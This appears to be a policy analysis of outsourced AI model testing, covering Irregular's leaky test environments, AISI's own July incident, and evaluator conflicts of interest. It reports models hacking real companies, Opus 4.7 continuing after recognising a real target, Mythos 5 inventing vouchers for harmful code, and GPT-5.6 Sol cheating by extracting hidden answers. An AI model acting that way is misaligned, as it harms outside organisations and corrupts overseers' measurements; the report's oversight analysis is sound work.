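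The models used basic, well-known methods, but some of the damage was real. In the worst of Anthropic's cases, the model took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, the model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's model changed the internal systems of the company it broke into.

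### One cause or several

Three developers had come forward by 7 August, when Irregular's spokesperson called their cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said there were "no current open issues". Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the firm declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients, because its investigation was still under way.

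It had affected at least one other client, Google. Irregular later told Axios that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). If so, Irregular already knew about Google when it declined to answer. A week later, on 14 August, it published its own account and said it had timed the release "to follow public comments from all relevant customers". Google did not comment publicly for another five weeks.

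Irregular attributes the problem to one scenario, in which its engineers invented a company name that happened to match a real web address. Because the environment was online, some models targeted the real site. Irregular argues that the later disclosures are therefore "not materially separate incidents". That explanation fits OpenAI's case and one of Anthropic's. But Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, and it describes a name clash in only one. All three involved an open connection to the internet.

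Changing the name is enough if the cause was one badly chosen name, but if nobody had checked whether the environment was sealed, every scenario that used it needs checking. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". In *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, he also points out that Irregular blamed the clash of names on human oversight, how little known the site was, and the chance that new sites appear after a test is written. Checking names again before each run, one of the firm's remedies, would mainly help with new sites.

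AISI does not appear to have commented publicly on its work with Irregular since the incidents. Irregular refused to discuss other clients, including AISI and Google. The 2024 contract was for research on safeguards and had expired ten months before the earliest known break-in, so the fault may not have affected it. The joint study of March 2026 is closer to the incidents in date, and also in subject, because it concerned hacking tasks. AISI could settle whether the fault affected its work by stating which of Irregular's environments it used, if any, and whether it has checked the records.

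### Who controlled what

Irregular built the simulated networks and chose the made-up names. OpenAI and Meta also blame it for the open connection, which both call a misconfiguration. Anthropic calls it a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and says neither side knew about it. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that normally use the internet. If so, the connection may have worked as Irregular's engineers intended, and the mistake was that nobody had written down whether a particular test should have it.

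The developers controlled the models and decided to run them without the filters that block hacking in public versions. They had also trained how the models respond when something looks wrong, which made a difference. Anthropic's oldest model in the group, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and kept going, while the newest one stopped. Google says its model stopped each time. Anthropic also wrote the instruction about internet access and had transcripts of the runs, which let it find the incidents within two days of looking.

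Anthropic lists precautions that either side could have taken, such as checking every route to the internet before the test, watching the logs during it, and reading more transcripts afterwards. Each organisation may have assumed that the other had taken them.

AISI controlled none of this because the developers had ordered the tests. If AISI had ordered them, its contract could have required a sealed network, live monitoring and immediate notice of any problem. But it would also have needed the developer to supply a model with its filters off. Three organisations would then have had to agree on the setup, which would have increased the risk of a misunderstanding like the one that had already occurred between two of them.

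Politicians may hold the client responsible whatever the contract says. On 7 August the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive rather than to Irregular, calling such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". She asked whether Meta's staff had monitored the tests in real time, who had approved the reduced safeguards, and when Meta had told the victim. A British minister could expect similar questions from Parliament about a contractor working for AISI.

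### Who tells the victims, and who pays

Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations itself, on the same day it told Irregular. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in. Google's security team also contacted the organisations that its model had attacked. OpenAI says the affected parties in its case know, but it does not say who told them. Irregular says it made sure they knew.

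None of them has pointed to a law that required this. Data protection laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but it cannot report a break-in it has not noticed. If the company behind the break-in keeps quiet, the victim may never find out that its passwords have leaked. It would be safer to agree before a test who will warn outsiders, how quickly, and which regulator to tell. The developer seems the natural choice to give the warning, because it has the transcripts, but a testing firm that finds the problem first should not have to wait for its client's permission.

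Telling the public is a separate decision. Google knew about its incidents in July but did not think they warranted public disclosure because its model had caused no harm and had stopped, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison (2026) in *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*. If Google was right about the harm, its victims lost little because of the lack of disclosure. But other users of Irregular's tests, including governments, could have used the information to check their own tests.

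The victims bear the cost unless someone agrees or is forced to compensate them. Criminal law probably won't help much, because Britain's Computer Misuse Act and its American counterpart are mainly aimed at people who knowingly or intentionally gain unauthorised access, and nobody at Irregular or the developers seems to have meant to attack a real company. By mid-August neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had told regulators or whether any victim was considering legal action.

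A victim could sue for negligence instead. Anthropic's list of missed precautions would help such a claim, as would its statement that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", though that is a promise about repairs, not an admission of legal fault. A court might reduce the damages because, as Irregular notes, the real website "lacked several common security practices". The contract between Irregular and a developer, which is private, would affect how they divide the damages.

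Outsourcing could affect whether someone harmed by a test can claim against a government. In English law, a client is not normally liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but it is liable for its own careless instructions and can be liable when the work is exceptionally dangerous. A victim has a claim against the government if AISI's own staff run a test carelessly, but if a contractor does, the victim may have to sue a private company that is in another country and may not have the money to pay. A government that outsources hacking tests could require the supplier to carry insurance, or could itself promise to compensate outsiders.

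### Whether outsourcing was the cause

AISI also had an accident that same month, in a test it had designed and run itself. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published in early August, describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

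In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code. A human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had connected these tests to the internet so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. It had switched off the developers' filters and had not told the models what they must not do online. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for older models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. As far as AISI's account shows, no contractor was involved in these mistakes.

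Developers have had similar accidents without an outside tester. Besides the Hugging Face incident, Willison's log includes unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia's sites, which the Wikimedia Foundation confirmed. These incidents all involved a capable model with a route to the internet and nobody watching it closely enough.

Outsourcing seems to have contributed to the problem at Irregular, because one organisation told the model that it was offline while another controlled the connection. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the simulation largely because of that false instruction. An in-house team can make the same mistake, as the error in AISI's own instructions shows, but it is easier to make when two companies each control part of the setup.

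At AISI, 8% of runs went wrong, while Irregular puts its own rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. This difference does not show that Irregular was safer, because AISI gave every run internet access and used some of the most capable models available on a very hard task.

AISI's security team spotted unusual traffic three days after the activity began, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour. Anthropic's earliest incident, by contrast, went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. AISI was partly lucky, because it was relying on general security monitoring, not a system designed to watch the test. Irregular says the problem was hard to see because it usually appeared hundreds of steps into a run, in logs already full of deliberate hacking. Justin Elze of TrustedSec, another security firm, told The Record that this seemed like a problem to solve "before offering your testing services".

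The joint study with AISI adds to the difficulty. If evaluators must let models work longer to see what they can do, they will also have longer logs to search and more late steps where something can go wrong.

AISI was also more open with the public than Irregular was, but no faster in telling the developers. OpenAI says it heard from AISI on 3 August, six days after AISI detected the incident. Irregular told OpenAI two days after receiving Anthropic's alert. In its public account, AISI named the models and gave the number of actions and the dates. Its technical report, 35 pages long according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, listed five possible contributing factors. In October AISI followed up with an update on its security changes and an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Irregular has never published a total number of incidents.

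A public body has reasons to be open that a private supplier lacks. AISI answers to ministers and Parliament, and its purpose is to find and explain such behaviour, while Irregular has to protect its customers' secrets and its own reputation. A government that outsources a test therefore cannot rely on the supplier to publish a failure, and should keep the right to do so itself.

### Why one fault reached four developers

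After Anthropic's report, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised that "two lab disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern". Within a week, OpenAI, Meta and AISI had also reported incidents. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all run models in environments built by the same firm, so their cases were not four independent signs that developers are careless.

Suppose a testing firm has a one-in-ten chance of a serious fault in a given year, and a fault affects all its clients. If four developers use four different firms, and the faults are independent, the chance that all four developers are affected in the same year is one in 10,000. If they share one firm, it is one in ten. The average number of affected developers is 0.4 a year either way. Sharing a firm raises the chance of a year without any failures from about 66% to 90%, but it also means that when one developer's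 tests fail, so do the other three developers' tests, which would probably still work if they used separate firms.

Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, Irregular paused the affected tests, and AISI stopped its own related runs on 28 July. These pauses briefly interrupted much of the world's testing of models' hacking ability. A government that had relied on Irregular alone would have lost its tests when it most needed to know what the models could do.

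Sharing a supplier also makes results less independent. If AISI and a developer both get their figures from Irregular's environments, a flaw in those environments could distort both sets in the same direction, and their agreement would be mistaken for confirmation. The open connection could also have affected scores, since a model that spent hundreds of steps attacking the wrong company was not solving the task, and a model that looked up help online may have found the task easier.

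But sharing has advantages. Four developers can compare their models more fairly on the same test, and a firm that sees many models learns faster which tests still work. A single repair also protects all the firm's clients. Once Anthropic had found the fault, Irregular could warn its other clients within days, whereas four separate firms might each have had to discover a similar fault themselves.

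Irregular seems to have warned the developers quickly, but *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the public learned of the four cases over seven weeks. Irregular deferred to its clients on timing, and each had its own reasons. A client outside the group would have had to work out from the news whether its own tests were affected. Irregular now says that the industry needs clearer ways to share such information and that firms should agree in advance how to handle evidence such as transcripts. A government could require in its contracts that a supplier report any fault in an environment the government also uses, even if another client's test revealed it. The supplier would not have to name the other client.

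Using more suppliers helps only if they are independent of each other. Two firms that copy the same software or hire from the same few teams may make the same mistake. In this case even the outside reviewers overlap, since Anthropic and AISI both asked METR, one of the original Taskforce partners, for an independent review of their incidents.

AISI is less exposed to failures at Irregular than a developer that depends on the firm, because it has its own staff and cyber ranges and has bought hacking exercises from Rethink Priorities. AISI's accident in July shows that in-house tests can fail too. But they are unlikely to fail at the same time and for the same reason as a contractor's tests, unless AISI builds them on the contractor's environments.

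## Conflict-of-interest rules applied to SecureBio and other evaluators

Like Irregular, other evaluators work for both developers and governments. SecureBio, a Massachusetts biosecurity nonprofit, writes biology tests for CAISI and the AI Office, and developers pay to use its tests on their own models. American procurement law treats this as a possible organizational conflict of interest and has detailed rules on when an agency may hire such a supplier.

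### Three kinds of conflict

The US government's proposed rules, *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (Federal Register, January 2025), define three kinds of conflict.

"Unequal access to information" means a bidder has information from the government that its rivals lack. Suppose CAISI hires a firm to check draft biology questions. The firm would learn which topics CAISI cares about and where earlier suppliers did badly, which would help it compete when CAISI next invites bids. The proposal calls experience from earlier government work a "natural advantage" and does not treat it as unfair in itself.

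"Biased ground rules" means that a firm has influenced the terms of a later contract that it could win. For example, if SecureBio helped CAISI specify a new virology test, it might describe a test much like its own Virology Capabilities Test. It could do this honestly, because it presumably thinks its design is good.

"Impaired objectivity" means that a firm has a reason to give the government biased advice. Scale AI would have this problem if it graded one of Meta's models for CAISI, since Meta owns almost half of Scale.

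Unequal access and biased ground rules mainly harm rival bidders, which in turn raises the price and lowers the quality of what the government buys. Impaired objectivity is more dangerous in model testing because a biased evaluator could report that a dangerous model is safe.

### Which remedies work

| Remedy | Unequal access to information | Biased ground rules | Impaired objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
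| Avoidance | Give all bidders the same information | Write the specification in-house, or consult several firms | Buy only work that needs no judgement, or use another supplier |
| Separate teams | Often enough | Little help | Little help |
| Disclosure | Lets officials share the information more widely | Lets officials rewrite the terms | Lets readers treat the result with more caution |
| Limits on future work | Stop the firm from using its head start | Usually enough | Help if the firm hopes for later work |

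A barrier between separate teams, which lawyers call a firewall, can keep CAISI's plans from the people who write a firm's next bid. It does much less to protect objectivity, because an evaluator who has never met the colleagues working for OpenAI still knows that OpenAI's fees help pay everyone's salary.

The government can also go ahead without resolving the conflict. Under the 2025 proposal, an official could accept some risk of bias if the expected benefit outweighed it and the risk seemed manageable. A waiver goes further by letting the head of the agency, or a senior official with delegated authority, set aside a rule if they decide that applying it would not be in the government's interest. That may be sensible when only one firm can do an urgent job, but it doesn't make the firm more impartial.

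### The American rules in force

Congress ordered new conflict-of-interest rules in December 2022. The law firm Haynes Boone traces the statute to public outcry over a consultancy that advised drug companies and the US drug regulator at the same time. The consultancy was McKinsey. In April 2022, staff of the House oversight committee reported that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the regulator and opioid makers on related topics, some at the same time. McKinsey replied that it had not advised the regulator on specific drugs or on regulatory policy. In December 2024, it agreed to pay $650 million to settle criminal and civil cases over its work for Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. The civil settlement covered an allegation that McKinsey had failed to tell the regulator about its conflicts.

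The regulator had relied on McKinsey to disclose its own conflicts. Consultancies usually keep their client lists confidential, so officials can hardly check whether a firewall exists or whether the same people work on both sides of it. SecureBio's conflicts are easier to identify because it publishes a good deal about its clients.

The new conflict rules are still unfinished, more than two years after the statute's deadline. The government left them out when it rewrote the relevant part of its procurement rules in September 2025, deferring them to a separate process, according to Schwabe (2025), another law firm. In June 2026 the government proposed permanent versions of twenty rewritten parts (Pillsbury, 2026). The list in Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) does not include Part 9, which contains the existing conflict rules.

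Those older rules therefore still apply, although some agencies may use slightly different interim wording. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest* (2026) covers nonprofits as well as companies. An official must look for conflicts early and "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" significant ones before awarding a contract. The official must document this judgement only if there is a substantive issue. NIST does not seem to have published anything about SecureBio's conflicts, but that is weak evidence about whether it considered them.

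A firm that helps write a work statement normally may not supply the work unless it is the only source, it took part in the design, or more than one contractor helped with the statement. In a field as small as AI biology testing, at least one of these exceptions could often apply.

In one example from the regulation that is close to model testing, a contractor that helps an agency evaluate licence applications should not advise any of the applicants during the contract or for a reasonable time afterwards. CAISI does not license models, so this does not directly cover SecureBio's work for it. The example would be more relevant if the White House made a model's release depend on CAISI's tests. It fits the AI Office's work better, but American procurement law does not apply to that office.

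The 2025 proposal would exempt purchases below the "simplified acquisition threshold", which rose to $350,000 in October 2025. SecureBio's only known order from CAISI, placed later that month, was for $331,800, so the proposed rules might not have covered it unless officials counted the whole $3 million arrangement. Neither the old rules nor the proposed ones would cover Scale AI's research agreement, because it is not a procurement contract.

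### British and European rules

The conflict-of-interest rules in Britain's Procurement Act 2023, sections 81 to 83, focus on the people who do the buying. A department must take all reasonable steps to identify conflicts among people who act for it in a purchase or influence its decisions. It must try to prevent these conflicts from unfairly helping or harming any supplier. If a conflict gives a supplier an unfair advantage that the department cannot remove, the department must exclude that supplier. It must also prepare a conflicts assessment before it advertises and keep it under review. If a reasonable person might wrongly suspect a conflict, the assessment must explain how the department will show that there is none.

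These duties would cover an AISI official who owned shares in a bidder, and a company that helped AISI choose suppliers, as Capgemini may have done under an earlier law. They do not clearly cover a testing firm's income from OpenAI, because the firm sells to AISI and has no part in the buying decision. DSIT would have to deal with that income through the contract, for example by requiring the firm to declare its developer clients and keep the list up to date.

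The Act exempts some research and development contracts altogether, so they need no conflicts assessment under it. To qualify, a contract must be for services for the benefit of the public and must not include goods or construction work. A contract to invent a new way of measuring deception might qualify, but one to recruit volunteers or run a standard test probably would not. The earlier regulations had a similar exemption, which may be why DSIT ticked a box in its early notices saying the purchases fell outside them.

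The European Commission's purchases come under the EU's Financial Regulation, whose conflict-of-interest rules cover suppliers. The Commission can reject a bidder that has a "professional conflicting interest", meaning past or current work that affects its ability to do the contract impartially. This rule became stricter after the European Ombudsman criticised the Commission in 2020 for not looking harder at possible conflicts before it hired the asset manager BlackRock to study sustainability rules for banks.

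The Commission's standard service contracts also require suppliers to report conflicts that arise during the work and let the Commission demand further action. If the contract for Lot 1 of the AI safety tender includes these terms, SecureBio should tell the AI Office when it takes on a developer as a client whose models it may help to assess.

### Who pays SecureBio

*SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of the division's work in 2025, lists most of the division's funding sources, including grants from the "Foundation Model Forum". This is presumably the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member companies use outside assessments to confirm their own safety claims.

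| Who pays | What for | Known amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Some pre-release tests, expert baselines, quality checks and licences for SecureBio's tests | Not public |
| Frontier Model Forum (probably) | Research on AI agents and operational security | Not public |
| OpenAI Foundation | Outbreak monitoring by SecureBio's separate Detection division | $17.2 million |
| Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder | Several years of work on AI | Not public |
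| CAISI | Biology research and development | $331,800 |
| European Commission | Biology tests in Lot 1 | A share of up to €1.8 million |

SecureBio asks some developers to cover the cost of a test and accepts no payment for other tests. It promises to disclose in all its public reports whether the developer covered the cost. OpenAI paid the costs of SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but the post reporting the results does not mention this.

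The OpenAI Foundation's grant is larger than any of the known government contracts. SecureBio's AI and Detection divisions have separate leaders and budgets, and the grant gives neither OpenAI nor the foundation formal control over what SecureBio publishes about models. But the foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and the two have almost the same board. SecureBio's leaders might therefore worry that a harsh report from one division could keep the other from getting its next grant.

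SecureBio also helps developers make their models safer. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio supplied lists of dangerous biological topics, which developers used to filter training data for several frontier models. If SecureBio later tests what those models know about biology, it is partly checking its own work. This could bias its judgement even if the developers never paid it.

### Grading a client's model

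If CAISI asked SecureBio to assess the biological risk from OpenAI's next model while OpenAI was also a paying client of SecureBio, that would be a clear case of impaired objectivity. Its severity would depend on which parts of the test needed judgement.

The GPT-5.5 test included several sets of fixed questions, which CAISI could rerun if it had the questions and the grading software. SecureBio (2026) also had three of its scientists spend about 22 hours in open conversation with the model. They described its refusals as "relatively robust" but found that benign framing could sometimes weaken them. Another tester can't easily rerun those conversations, and a different scientist might reasonably have called the refusals "fragile".

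SecureBio has published unwelcome findings about OpenAI's models. Its GPT-5.5 report, published while the foundation was still considering the grant, warned that the model sometimes refused a request and then gave much of the answer anyway. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the later model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models. These reports are good evidence against crude influence, but they can't rule out milder wording or a decision not to pursue a suspicion, because an outsider would see neither.

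Separate teams would not help much, because SecureBio's AI division depends on the same small group of biologists. CAISI could avoid most of the conflict by buying the questions from SecureBio, running them itself and paying someone without ties to OpenAI to do the open-ended part of the testing. If it still wanted SecureBio's opinion, it could ask a second supplier to judge the same transcripts without seeing SecureBio's conclusions.

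### Using a test that a client has seen

Developers know SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test well. All the leading American developers have cited SecureBio's tests in their safety documents, and several have bought licences. The Commission's Lot 1 team is now integrating this test into the AI Office's framework, so the regulator may assess companies with a test they have already practised on.

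This is a problem of unequal access, although the advantage goes to the companies being tested rather than to rival bidders. To guard against it, SecureBio forbids developers to train on any part of its tests. It withholds the answers to its private tests from developers and reports only summary scores, so they can't tell which questions a model got wrong. It also keeps a separate set of questions that no outsider sees, and regularly checks whether models perform differently on them.

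A developer could still benefit from the questions without training on them. Suppose it tested ten versions of a model on the 322 questions and released the one with the lowest score, to make the model look less dangerous. If all ten were equally capable and their mistakes were independent, the lowest score would be about four percentage points too low on average. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller, but it could still matter if the score was close to a threshold.

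SecureBio's secret questions would help reveal this, but SecureBio also does the checking, and the developer is its client. The AI Office could ask for its own secret set of questions and run the comparison itself. Separate questions for each government would cost more, but fewer people would have seen them.

### Advising on a threshold

The Lot 1 consortium is supposed to help the AI Office decide which results should cause concern, and SecureBio's clients have a direct interest in that decision.

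If the AI Office wanted a threshold based on the Virology Capabilities Test, anyone at SecureBio who had seen the scores would know which clients each possible threshold affected. GPT-5.5 scored 52% and beat every human expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% when SecureBio ran it without OpenAI's coding software. A threshold of 50% would have covered both models, and one of 60% would have covered neither. There may be good scientific reasons for either number.

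SecureBio may also know an unreleased model's score and have promised to keep it secret. For example, it tested GPT-5.5 before its release. If the AI Office asked whether any model was close to the proposed threshold, SecureBio could be obliged to give the Commission a full answer while also being bound to keep OpenAI's results confidential.

The choice of test can also create a conflict of interest. SecureBio suggests in *AI and Biotechnology Risks* that developers can use its measurements directly in their own safety policies. If the Commission adopted one of SecureBio's tests, more developers would probably want a licence for it, so SecureBio would gain from rules it had helped to write.

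Disclosure is not enough, because the AI Office can't tell how much a client relationship influenced a recommended threshold. It would be safer for SecureBio to supply data on how hard the questions are and how well experts do on them, then leave before the others discuss the threshold. The AI Office could also choose its method for setting the threshold before anyone sees current models' scores. Banning SecureBio from advising developers about the same threshold during the contract, and for a year or two afterwards, would remove most of the remaining incentive to favor clients.

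### Evaluators that refuse developers' money

METR takes no payment from AI companies. Its funding comes mainly from donations, and AISI is among its funders. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to help the AI Office assess loss-of-control risks, probably under the tender's third lot. METR's *Why donate?* also rules out donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or made at their direction. This is stricter than its earlier policy. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that it was open to donations from some of these employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding.

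METR still depends on AI companies for free access to their models, which it uses for both tests and general research. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had to review and approve the report, and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR (2026) did not change its conclusions after the review, but warned that the public should not treat the test as "robust formal oversight".

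That evaluation also shows how much a result can depend on the evaluator's judgement. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published both figures but did not rely on either. A less careful evaluator, or one with a client to please, could have published only the more convenient figure.

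METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of METR's incentives to please the four developers in an earlier project. The companies could leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their confidential information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It had refused payment, which removed one reason to please the companies, but it still needed their cooperation for the next project.

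Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite view on payment. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, but never one that depends on the result. It refuses other grants or investments from organisations whose models it tests, and removes staff with a financial interest from the evaluation. SecureBio's grant from the OpenAI Foundation would probably break Apollo's rule on grants, if the foundation and OpenAI count as one organisation. METR's rule would exclude SecureBio's paid tests as well.

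Some of the evaluators' donors have also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, both of which have supported METR. Moskovitz is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, which supports SecureBio. There is no sign that any of them has tried to influence a test, and some may no longer stand to gain personally from the shares. But a disclosure that named only the foundation would not reveal the donor's tie to Anthropic.

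Donors may also prefer research that finds serious risks, especially if fear of those risks is why they give. This could lead an evaluator to overstate risks, while fees from a developer could lead it to understate them. An evaluator with both sources of income may be less afraid of losing either, though this does not make the biases cancel out.

### New standards for evaluators

Most of the new guidance is about how to test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the network of government testing institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) for third-party evaluators. It covers choosing a benchmark, bringing out a model's full ability and debugging the test, but has no section on independence. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to explain what claim they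 are testing and how they checked for cheating or leaked questions. It does not ask them to state who paid, so an evaluator could follow both documents and still have a serious conflict of interest.

Canada's testing institute goes a little further. Its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department (ISED), proposes that evaluators at least signal potential conflicts of interest.

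The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, deals with conflicts more directly. SecureBio developed it with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations. It covers access to models, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and the protection of sensitive information. Staff of SecureBio and METR also helped to write a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, described in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). Evaluators should help to write such standards because they know where tests go wrong. But they also have an interest in standards that they can already meet, so a government that adopts one should get advice from people who do not sell tests.

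The European AI Office has started work on official requirements for outside evaluators. Its *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to an online workshop on evaluators' independence and qualifications, planned for 15 July. The office would choose participants for their experience of testing models or their published work on AI governance. It does not appear to have published any requirements since.

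The workshop covered evaluators that developers hire to help them follow the Code of Practice. The AI Office explicitly excluded experts whom the Commission may appoint to run its own evaluations. If the AI Office adopts separate standards for the two groups, SecureBio could count as independent enough to test a model for OpenAI but not for the Commission, or the reverse. A stricter rule for the Commission's evaluators would make sense, because their tests could lead to a fine.

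An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that frontier developers pay into a common fund for assessments, starting with the members of the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator would then not depend on funding from the company whose model it was testing. It would still depend on the industry as a whole, so someone other than the developers would need to choose the evaluators.

### Whether strict rules would leave enough suppliers

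Evaluators and officials can reply, with good reason, that a ban on developers' money would leave almost nobody to hire. NIST's demand for experience with frontier models already favoured firms that had worked with developers. When GPT-5.6 came out, *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described METR's test as inconclusive and SecureBio's results as the only independent ones available. METR can refuse developers' fees, but it specialises in what AI agents can do, not in virology. Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, so other evaluators might not survive on it.

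American nuclear regulation has faced the same shortage for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had its own conflict-of-interest statute since 1978, and the general procurement rules do not cover purchases governed by such a law. A company that wants to do research or evaluation for the commission must disclose its relevant interests. The commission may sign only after finding that a conflict is unlikely or that the contract's terms avoid it. If it can find neither, it may proceed only if the contract is in the national interest and includes terms that reduce the conflict. NIST works from the opposite presumption and must award the contract to the winning bidder unless it finds a conflict that cannot be avoided or mitigated.

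But the nuclear regulator also relies on the Energy Department's national laboratories, which work for a department that promotes nuclear power. In 2005 Congress let the regulator hire the labs even when it could not reduce a conflict, as long as it had adequate justification. Congress kept a strict rule for most suppliers but made an exception for those the regulator would find hardest to replace.

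The strict rule also depends on honest disclosure. In 2008 a jury found that SAIC, a large contractor, had hidden its ties to companies with an interest in recycling slightly radioactive material while it advised the regulator on such recycling. An appeals court later ordered a new trial on part of the case.

The shortage of suppliers is a strong argument against banning everyone who has worked for a developer, but a much weaker one against limiting which tasks they do. CAISI and the AI Office can let SecureBio write questions, measure how well experts answer them and train officials to run the test. They need someone else only to judge the models of SecureBio's clients and to choose the thresholds. For those tasks too, the government could remove one conflict by paying for the test itself. Even CAISI's budget would cover another 22 hours of conversation between three biologists and a new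 model.

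## Who answers for a finding that a contractor helped to produce

A second group of biologists could give CAISI another opinion on a model, but someone would then have to choose between the two. American law reserves such decisions for government staff.

### What only officials may do

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an "inherently governmental function" as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The term covers decisions that commit the United States to a course of action, but it normally excludes gathering information for officials or advising them. A company may therefore tell CAISI that a model is dangerous, but it may not decide for CAISI whether to warn the public.

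A 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office adds that an official's signature is not always enough. If a contractor's report leaves the official with no real decision to make, the contractor has in effect taken over a function reserved for government. The letter also covers work that is legal to outsource but close to a reserved function, such as analysing policy options. Agencies that buy such work need enough expert staff to stay in control of it. They should also identify the contractor's part if Congress or the public might mistake it for the government's own.

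| Step of an evaluation | What a contractor may do | What officials must do |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Describe attackers and estimate their chances | Decide which risks the agency will act on |
| Tasks, baselines, running and grading | All of the technical work | Decide what to buy, and accept or reject it |
| Interpretation | Explain the score and recommend a threshold | Adopt a threshold and issue the agency's finding |
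| Response | Set out the options | Choose one and answer to Congress |

The policy letter reserves even the drafting of replies to Congress for government employees. A contractor could write every question in a test, but a government employee would have to draft the agency's reply to a senator who asked about the test.

A contractor's work can determine the conclusion even when a government official makes the final judgment. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that two extra weeks of work on one model's prompts and tools raised its score on hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. Suppose an agency has set a threshold of 50%. A contractor that stops early reports 45%, and one that works for two more weeks reports 54%. The official applies the threshold correctly both times but reaches opposite conclusions. To stay in control, the agency has to specify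 the amount of effort in advance, or at least get a record of what the contractor tried.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, was about eight months behind the best American models. The developer's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI used nine tests, listed here with the scores of DeepSeek's model and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about two months old.

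| Test | Who made it | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | CAISI, from Arizona State University's exercises | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | CAISI | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | ARC Prize Foundation | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Academic researchers and OpenAI | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | OpenAI | 72% | 74% |
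| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Academic researchers | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | A training programme for contestants | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Princeton students | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Stanford students | 94% | 96% |

Outsiders made seven of the nine tests, but the long gap comes mostly from the two they didn't make and one they did, ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's model was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on those three tests, and ahead or no more than five points behind on the other six. OpenAI had an interest in how its models compared with a Chinese rival's, yet on OpenAI's science test DeepSeek's model did slightly better than Anthropic's and tied with OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 mini.

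CAISI mentioned no paid contractor. Perhaps none took part, but "CAISI-developed" could also include work that the center bought. One contractor, Analygence, had by then been under contract for eight months to write hacking tasks for CAISI.

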